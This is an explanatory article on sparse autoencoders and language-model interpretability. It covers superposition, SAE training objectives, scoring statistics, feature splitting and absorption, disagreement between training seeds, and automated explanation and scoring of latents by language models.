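# Ground truth for interpretable features: what counts as interpretable, and what scoring by language models can show

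## What is a feature, and why do researchers score them?

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying what goes on inside them. Most of the work on features concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for every token. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text, while the model's weights are set during training and then stay the same for every text.

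A network's activations are easy to print, but a reader learns almost nothing from them because the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in Arabic or a line of code containing an error. They write a short description of each candidate feature and score the description, since it may be wrong.

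The natural place to look for a feature is a single neuron. A neuron is one position in the list of activations, at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word for such layers because the positions elsewhere are arbitrary. One could rotate the axes there and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the model would compute the same outputs from different activations. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, such as the neurons for curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.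 Researchers call this polysemanticity. Knowing that the language model's neuron is active is not enough to determine which of those four kinds of text is in the input.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. (This assumes that features are directions, a claim called the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers dispute.) A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*.

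Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to represent five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, a network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

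This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The network can filter out that much. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active together, their contributions add up to 0.62, and the absent feature looks more than half present. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input, so that such collisions are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that frequent features may need directions with less interference. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far any of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

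A neuron can also come to represent several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron marks only the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron marks the first two features without distinguishing them, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. They concluded that no change of architecture would make every neuron in a language model represent a single feature, and that researchers have to separate the activations into features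 after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for taking them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rewrite the activations of the network under study (the subject model) as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the whole stock is the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In their version an encoder first computes how active each latent is:

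$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **x** is the subject model's activation vector for one token, a list of *D* numbers, and *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**) is the activation of latent *i*. The encoder weights **w**<sub>*i*</sub> work as a template: the product **w**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x** is large when **x** points the same way. The number *b<sub>i</sub>* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

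$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, **b** is a learned constant, and *F* is the number of latents, which is normally much larger than *D*. Training looks for the weights, offsets and directions that make the following loss small, where E stands for the average over many tokens and double bars for the length of a vector:

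$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every active latent, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. With more latents than dimensions, there are many ways to reconstruct **x**, most of which use a large number of latents at once. The penalty pushes the SAE towards solutions that use few. It includes the length of **d**<sub>*i*</sub> because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

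Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity more directly. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen family of open models, keeps only the 50 or 100 largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations by explained variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations. If the variance is 100 and the mean squared error is 35, the explained variance is 0.65. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 0.65.

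Neither term of the loss measures meaning, so researchers can only hope that sparse reconstruction will produce latents that a person can name. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish latents from features, as McDougall and colleagues do. A latent is a unit that the SAE has learned, and a feature is a property that the subject model is supposed to represent. Much of the literature calls both features.

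### From a latent to an explanation

One latent in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is now a standard example. To find out what it responds to, Templeton and colleagues ran a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collected the passages on which the latent was most active, called its activating examples. One mentions a local park "right next to the Golden Gate bridge", another compares the colour of a different bridge with that of the one in San Francisco, and a third comes from travellers who hoped to see it before sunset. The researchers therefore gave the latent the explanation, or label, "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The label also fits some inputs they had not examined when they wrote it. The latent is strongly active on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, and on images of the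 bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

The explanation fits the latent's weaker activations less well, as these occur on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons: activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, interference may be contributing to the activations, or the explanation may be slightly wrong.

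They chose this latent because it is tidy. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary case, a latent whose activating examples include the phrases "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer, a language model, described the latent as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. This description fits the examples, but it would also fit "walked north", and the examples do not show whether the latent is active on that phrase.

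There are too many latents to check each one by hand. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* hold from about 16,000 latents to 1 million. Those in *Qwen-Scope* hold between 32,000 and 128,000, but every layer has its own dictionary, so a 64-layer model with 80,000 latents per layer has about 5 million in total. Some latents are dead, meaning that they never become active on a large sample of text. In the 34-million dictionary, 65% were dead. Checking the remaining 12 million at one minute each would take one person close to a century of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of having a language model write a million explanations at 200 dollars.

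So many explanations need checking that a language model usually does that too. As the scorer, it reads an explanation and predicts where the latent is active. Researchers use the resulting autointerpretability scores to discard bad explanations, tune the procedure that writes them, and compare whole SAEs. Errors matter in practice because people act on the labels. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt had begun to mix Chinese into its answer. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped. Someone who searches a dictionary for such a latent by its label needs the label to be right.

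### The statistics behind the scores

When the scorer predicts a strength for each token, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. It asks whether the predicted values rise and fall together with the real ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the real activation on token *t*, *p<sub>t</sub>* the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that on four tokens the real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 4 and 8. Then *r* is 40 divided by the square root of 48 × 44, or about 0.87. A perfect match gives 1 and no linear relation gives 0. Only the pattern counts: predictions of 0, 0, 40 and 80 would also score 0.87.

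In other tests, the scorer answers yes or no. Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages activate a latent, and a scorer answers "active" for 12 passages and is right about 8 of them. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the active passages that it found, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Plain accuracy is 99.4%, but a scorer that answered "inactive" every time would get 99%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rate on active passages (0.8) with the success rate on inactive ones (986 out of 990, or 0.996). The scorer in the example gets 0.90, and the one that always answers "inactive" gets 0.5.

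AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the scorer gives a degree of confidence. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active passage receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. If two active passages get 0.9 and 0.4, and three inactive ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the active passage has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike precision and recall, AUROC does not depend on the confidence cutoff between yes and no.

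Papers that report precision and recall differ in what they treat as the classifier and what as the target, and swapping the two turns precision into recall. Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as a classifier that should pick out the passages on which the latent is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat the latent as a classifier that should pick out the inputs on which a feature is present.

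Bricken and colleagues, for example, studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, which is the latent's precision as a detector of Arabic script. Precision is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% at its higher activations. The latent also has some regular gaps that lower its recall. It misses several instances of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic definite article, on which a different latent is active. Over 40 million tokens, the Pearson correlation between the latent and a computed measure of Arabic script was 0.74.

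These numbers could be computed because Arabic script is defined independently of the SAE and of any language model's output. It occupies fixed blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, so a short program can check whether a token belongs to them. Bricken and colleagues picked the latent partly for that reason, and noted that nobody could easily write such a program for most of the others, such as one for text about fantasy games. They also looked for a single trustworthy measure of the quality of a whole dictionary and found none that satisfied them. Eight months later Templeton and colleagues still had no gold standard and used the training loss as a proxy. Every statistic above compares a prediction with a correct answer, and for most latents the only answer available is the record of where the latent was active. That record can be evidence against a proposed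 explanation, but it does not contain the right one or show whether the latent matches any feature of the subject model.

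## What counts as an interpretable feature, and why is there no answer key?

Researchers who call a latent interpretable may mean that a person can make sense of it, that its explanation is correct, or that the subject model uses what the latent represents. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A person can make sense of the Golden Gate Bridge latent because its activating examples have an obvious common subject. If someone had labelled it "bridges in Scotland", the explanation would be wrong, but the latent would be just as understandable. Being understandable and having an accurate label don't show whether later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet use that direction to compute the next token. Templeton and colleagues treated these questions separately, and set out to show both what their features represent and "how they function in the network".

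A network can represent a property it never uses. Suppose at some layer the activations for French text all lie on one side of a plane and those for English text on the other. A researcher can then tell the language from the activations. But as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out, later layers can map both groups to the same values, in which case the separation has no effect on the output.

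Showing that a network uses a feature therefore requires an experiment on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names three tests. A feature is necessary if the concept disappears from the model's responses when researchers switch the feature off. It is sufficient if switching on that feature alone produces the behaviour, and specific if the effect matches the concept and nothing else. A latent can fail the necessity test even though the network uses it, because other latents may carry the same concept.

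### What researchers mean by "feature" and "interpretable"

Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they apply the word to single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour), and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

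Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then a mixture such as "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be a property that people understand, but that would exclude an important chemical structure that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, had learned and that people might not understand at first. Their third definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote their paper with this one in mind, but called it slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early. It gives no practical test, since nobody can train the sufficiently large network and check. It is also hard to reconcile with the later argument by Bricken and colleagues that training can favour a mixed neuron even where nothing is in superposition.

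Researchers also disagree about what "interpretable" means. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones. They test this by asking people to find the odd passage out. The usual scoring procedure implicitly requires the meaning to fit into a short sentence, but their criterion does not. If no short sentence lets the scorer predict where a latent is active, the latent gets a low score, however easily people recognise the pattern.

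A common third criterion is monosemanticity, which requires a latent to have one meaning. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat this as one of five conditions on a dictionary. The other four are that each concept has only one latent, every concept has a latent, no latent is dead, and few latents are active on any one input. They concede that nobody can check directly whether a language model's latents are monosemantic, because that would require a complete list of the model's concepts and of the latents that match them. Whether a latent has one meaning also depends on how finely one divides concepts. A latent for mathematics has one meaning if mathematics counts as a single concept, but several if algebra and geometry count separately.

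Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that involves no reader at all. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for the same accuracy. If an average of *L*<sub>0</sub> latents are active on a token, out of a dictionary of *D*, and each activation strength takes *B* bits, the message for one token needs at most about

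$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latents are active. For one set of SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, *L*<sub>0</sub> is 65, *D* is 25,000 and *B* is 7, which gives about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. By the formula this costs about 2,000 bits, nearly all of them spent on naming the latent. (The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The comparison flatters the SAE a little, since its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing.

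Ayonrinde and colleagues require short messages, but also that each latent can be understood without looking at the others, which they call independent additivity. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, and no one could study how the two latents in every pair modify each other. When the team trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser dictionaries tended to memorise whole digits, and denser ones broke the digits into small fragments.

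The last criterion is that the network must use the feature as a variable in its own computation. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* includes this in its definition of a feature, which requires that the network extract a common representation for inputs that share some characteristic and that this representation influence what the network does afterwards.

These five criteria can disagree about the same latent. In the following table, "either" means that the description leaves the matter open.

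| What the latent is active on | A person can recognise it | It fits a short sentence | It has one meaning | It shortens the description | The network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rhythm of prose that readers recognise but have no word for | yes | no | yes | either | either |
| Mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles | yes | yes | no | either | either |
| A chemical structure that no one understands yet, on which the prediction depends | no | no | yes | either | yes |
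| Legal text in French, where being legal and being French are unrelated | yes | yes | yes | no | either |
| French text, in a network whose later layers discard the language | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, an example from Zhang and Wang, is awkward for the usual scoring procedure because an explanation that just lists both subjects would predict the latent well.

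Ayonrinde and colleagues work out the general case of the French legal text. Suppose half of all texts are legal, half are in French, and the two properties are independent. A dictionary with one latent for each property has one latent active on average and needs 2 bits per text. A dictionary with three latents, for texts that are only legal, only French, or both, has 0.75 active on average. Each latent is active on a quarter of the texts and takes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43 bits. The three-latent dictionary is therefore sparser but has a longer description length. If legal texts were always in French and all other texts never were, the joint latent alone would capture both properties in 1 bit, and it would be the best choice on both measures.

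### Why nobody knows the true features

The engineers who build a language model choose its architecture and training text, but no one specifies what the model should represent. By contrast, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that causal representation learning presupposes a set of true factors that generated the data. A researcher who renders pictures of a chair, for example, knows the chair's angle in each picture and can check whether a network has recovered it. No one has a comparable list of factors for the internal activity of a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that the field has to rely on proxies for the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). He adds that the features, if they exist, need not match human concepts. A model might have separate features for uppercase L and lowercase l, but none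 for the letter in general.

Reconstruction cannot identify the true features, because other features can add up to the same observed activations. Suppose a network takes red or blue circles and squares as input, and represents each one by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape. The colour vectors are **r** and **b**, the shape vectors are **c** and **s**, and all four have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The activation for a red circle is **r** + **c**.

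One dictionary has four latents, with the directions **r**, **b**, **c** and **s**. On a red circle, its latents for red and for circle are both active. Another dictionary has four latents with the directions **r** + **c**, **r** + **s**, **b** + **c** and **b** + **s**. On a red circle, only its latent for red circles is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ. Leaving out the factor λ, the penalty on a red circle is 1 + 1 = 2 for the dictionary of single properties. For the joint dictionary, it is the length of **r** + **c**, which is √2, or about 1.41. An SAE that limits the number of active latents directly would also favour the joint dictionary, since it needs one active latent where the other needs two.

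Training therefore favours the joint latents, even though we built the network to represent colours and shapes separately. Anyone who looked at the activating examples would find the latent for red circles clear, and the explanation "red circles" would predict its activations without error. The only mistake would be to infer that the network itself represents red circles as a single feature.

Reconstruction does not even determine the directions of the separate properties. Adding any vector to both colour directions and subtracting it from both shape directions leaves every sum of a colour and a shape unchanged. A researcher can therefore know exactly which inputs are red without knowing which direction represents red. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes reading off a feature's values from identifying its direction, and ranks both below any claim about how the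 network uses the feature.

### Splitting and absorption

In real SAEs, too, a latent that covers a broad concept in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

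Whether splitting is a fault depends on what one wants from a latent. Separate latents for algebra and geometry are easy to understand. But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *C²R* that these latents hide the general concept of mathematics, which the researchers think the model uses, and fill the dictionary with variants of one idea. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider splitting useful when it adds a new distinction and wasteful when it yields dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

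Feature absorption does more damage to explanations. Jin and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" and "small" because latents for those words activate instead. The natural explanation, "words starting with S", names a real property but wrongly predicts that the latent will activate on these words. An accurate explanation has to list the exceptions, which no one would guess from the activating examples because they never appear there. The gaps in the latent for Arabic script seem to be of this kind.

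Jin and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two latents, that the usual sparsity constraints favour both splitting and absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of size 3 in the direction for words starting with S, and a perpendicular component of size 4 for whatever else is special about the word. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. As in the red circle example, a single latent that points along the combined vector incurs a penalty of only √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the S latent does not activate. They think this happens because the penalty is computed separately for each input, so training does not encourage the SAE to use the same latent for the same property across inputs. They propose an extra penalty on latents with similar directions, computed over a whole batch of inputs. It discourages splitting and absorption when a certain condition on the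 size of the components holds. In their SAEs with 65,536 latents, the condition held for 88.1% of the pairs of latents involved in absorption.

### Different seeds, different sizes

If SAEs recovered a fixed set of true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. Because an SAE's latents have no natural order, an algorithm matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). Paulo and Belrose did this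 twice, once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings chose the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, and found that about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

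Many of the unmatched latents have good explanations, although on average they score lower than the matched ones. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was almost perpendicular to it, with a similarity of 0.10, and had a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other SAE could have missed the citation pattern.

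These results may mean that there is no fixed list of features to find, or that the list is far longer than any dictionary and each SAE learns a different part of it. The second explanation suggests that larger SAEs should agree more, since each would contain more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as the number of latents rose. They attributed the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can settle. Older designs that penalise the size of the activations agreed more than newer ones that keep only the largest few. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents in common between small SAEs of the older kind trained on GPT-2. Longer training also raised agreement. The figures of 30% and 42% therefore depend on the SAEs and the threshold used, so they are not fixed properties of the subject models.

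An SAE's size also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units do not break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they took latents from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same activations of GPT-2. Inserting a latent unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs containing that phrase, the smaller SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one.

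Larger dictionaries are more complete, but Leask and colleagues found that the latents in them are less atomic. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE using only 2,304 latents. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether such decompositions make sense, they gave a language model the explanations of the parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

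The decomposition is approximate, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts, because a meta-SAE is under the same sparsity pressure as any other SAE and someone had to choose its size too. A small dictionary misses features, a large one contains latents that look like compounds, and the training loss can't be used to find a size that avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly recommends presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several, and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

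### Features that are not directions

All of this assumes that features are directions and that the difficulty lies in finding the right ones. There are some good arguments for the first assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues point to the word vectors of early language models, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". They also observe that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property in a single step if the property is a direction. Other arrangements would take several layers to read, which they expected to be inefficient for networks.

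Some features may be curved. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others on a group of latents in a GPT-2 SAE that respond to the days of the week. The activations that these latents reconstruct form a cycle, as the days themselves do. An SAE can only describe a circle by placing separate directions around it, and nothing about the circle favors one set of points over another. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this could be one source of the disagreement between seeds, because each SAE might divide the same curved feature differently. A short explanation of any single latent would then describe an arbitrary piece of a feature that makes sense only as a whole.

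### Can researchers demand consistency?

Some researchers think the pessimism about SAEs has gone too far. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a fixed set, and the features' directions are distinct enough that no two such sums coincide. They also assume that the inputs are rich, which roughly means that all combinations of *K* features occur, at independently varying strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer latents active at once, and that any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

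The theorem does not apply to the red and blue shapes because they are not rich, since every colour and shape appears at one fixed strength. If the inputs also included a pale red circle, with an activation of 0.3**r** + **c**, the latent for red circles could not reconstruct it, either alone or combined with the other joint latents. Varied inputs can therefore favour the separate properties. How far the theorem applies to a real language model depends on whether the model's activations have this structure. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

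They also tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. The theory predicts that an SAE first finds the most common features and that larger SAEs keep them. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. In some cases, a general feature that had vanished through splitting in a medium-sized SAE came back in a larger one, as the theory predicts if the number of active latents is right. This is good evidence for a stable core, but it doesn't show what the remaining features are. It is also compatible with the low agreement between seeds, because 70% of 4,000 latents is only about 2% of a dictionary of 131,000.

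Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency across training runs routinely and choose their SAEs accordingly. A label is worth more if it carries over to the next SAE, and a circuit that someone has traced through unstable latents is hard for anyone else to verify. Their measure pairs up the latents of two SAEs in the best possible way and averages the cosine similarity of the decoder directions:

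$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\,\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

Here **d**<sub>*i*</sub> and **d**′<sub>*j*</sub> are directions from the two dictionaries and *n* is the number of pairs. On Pythia 160M, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations reached 0.80.

This result is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model and the same general type of SAE, because the two figures measure different things. An average similarity of 0.80 can include many pairs that fall below a threshold, and Song and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required agreement in the encoder too. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, trained them at another point in the model, and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency.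 Their result shows, as they say, that the choice of SAE makes a large difference, but it does not show that the remaining disagreement is harmless.

Consistency also depends on how often a latent is active. In the Pythia SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent averaged 0.96. The latents that matter most to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour are therefore likely to be the least reproducible. Pairs with similar directions also tend to have similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

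Song and colleagues support their proposal with an older theorem similar to the one by Peng and colleagues. It guarantees that two dictionaries will match if both reconstruct the data without error, with at most *k* latents active at once, and if different sparse combinations never produce the same vector. Real SAEs do not reconstruct without error. The theorem also relies on a suitable set of examples. The number of examples grows very quickly, and is already 940,800 for a dictionary of 16 latents with three active. Song and colleagues accept that interpretability may be good enough without consistency in exploratory work, but argue that a claim about a model's safety needs a measured level of stability to support it.

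Separately trained SAEs can still share latents that match no real feature. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Latents that appeared in both SAEs were more likely to match one of those features, with a correlation of 0.625. But in some runs, about 15 of the 512 latents in each SAE closely resembled latents in the other and matched none of the features in the data. Their rare activation distinguished them from the true features here, but many genuine features of text are also rarely active.

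## How does one language model explain a feature and another score the explanation?

Anyone who has a latent's activations can check how well an explanation predicts them, even if no one can say whether the latent matches a feature of the subject model. Researchers first automated this check for neurons and later applied it to SAE latents.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and picked out the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 read these passages with the activation on each token and wrote a short explanation.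 GPT-4 then received the explanation and some passages without their activations, and predicted the activation on every token, a task known as simulation. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Most neurons activate so rarely that a random sample of passages may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of strongly activating and random passages. These "top-and-random" samples became standard for simulation, although they give the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

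OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. In a post with the same title as the paper, OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models. They improved slowly with larger explainers.

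A low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that the scorer misapplied a good one, or that no short sentence describes the neuron. An experiment by Bills and colleagues bears on the last possibility. They started with random directions in one layer's activations instead of neurons. GPT-4 explained each direction and predicted its activations, and the team then adjusted the direction to correlate better with those predictions. After repeated rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. The comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for the score, but it shows that the same explainer and scorer could do well on other units, so the neurons' low scores were at least partly due to the neurons themselves.

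### From simulation to classification

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. That pipeline was the forerunner of delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper.

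The pipeline first records where each latent is active in 10 million tokens of text. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and a list of their activation strengths. Its instructions are to write a short description of what the examples have in common and not to list possible interpretations.

The explanation depends on which examples the explainer is given. For one latent, the strongest examples produced an explanation about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on one of the tests described below rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Broader samples produced better scores on average, but not for every latent. For a latent that responds to descriptions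 of food, the broader sample produced an explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession. Its accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the explanation based on the strongest examples.

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should serve mainly to distinguish passages that activate a latent from those that do not. A latent is off almost everywhere, so predicting its average strength wherever it should be active and zero elsewhere could capture most of the variation in its activations. Simulation had usually concentrated on activating passages, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed tasks in which the scorer classifies both activating and non-activating passages.

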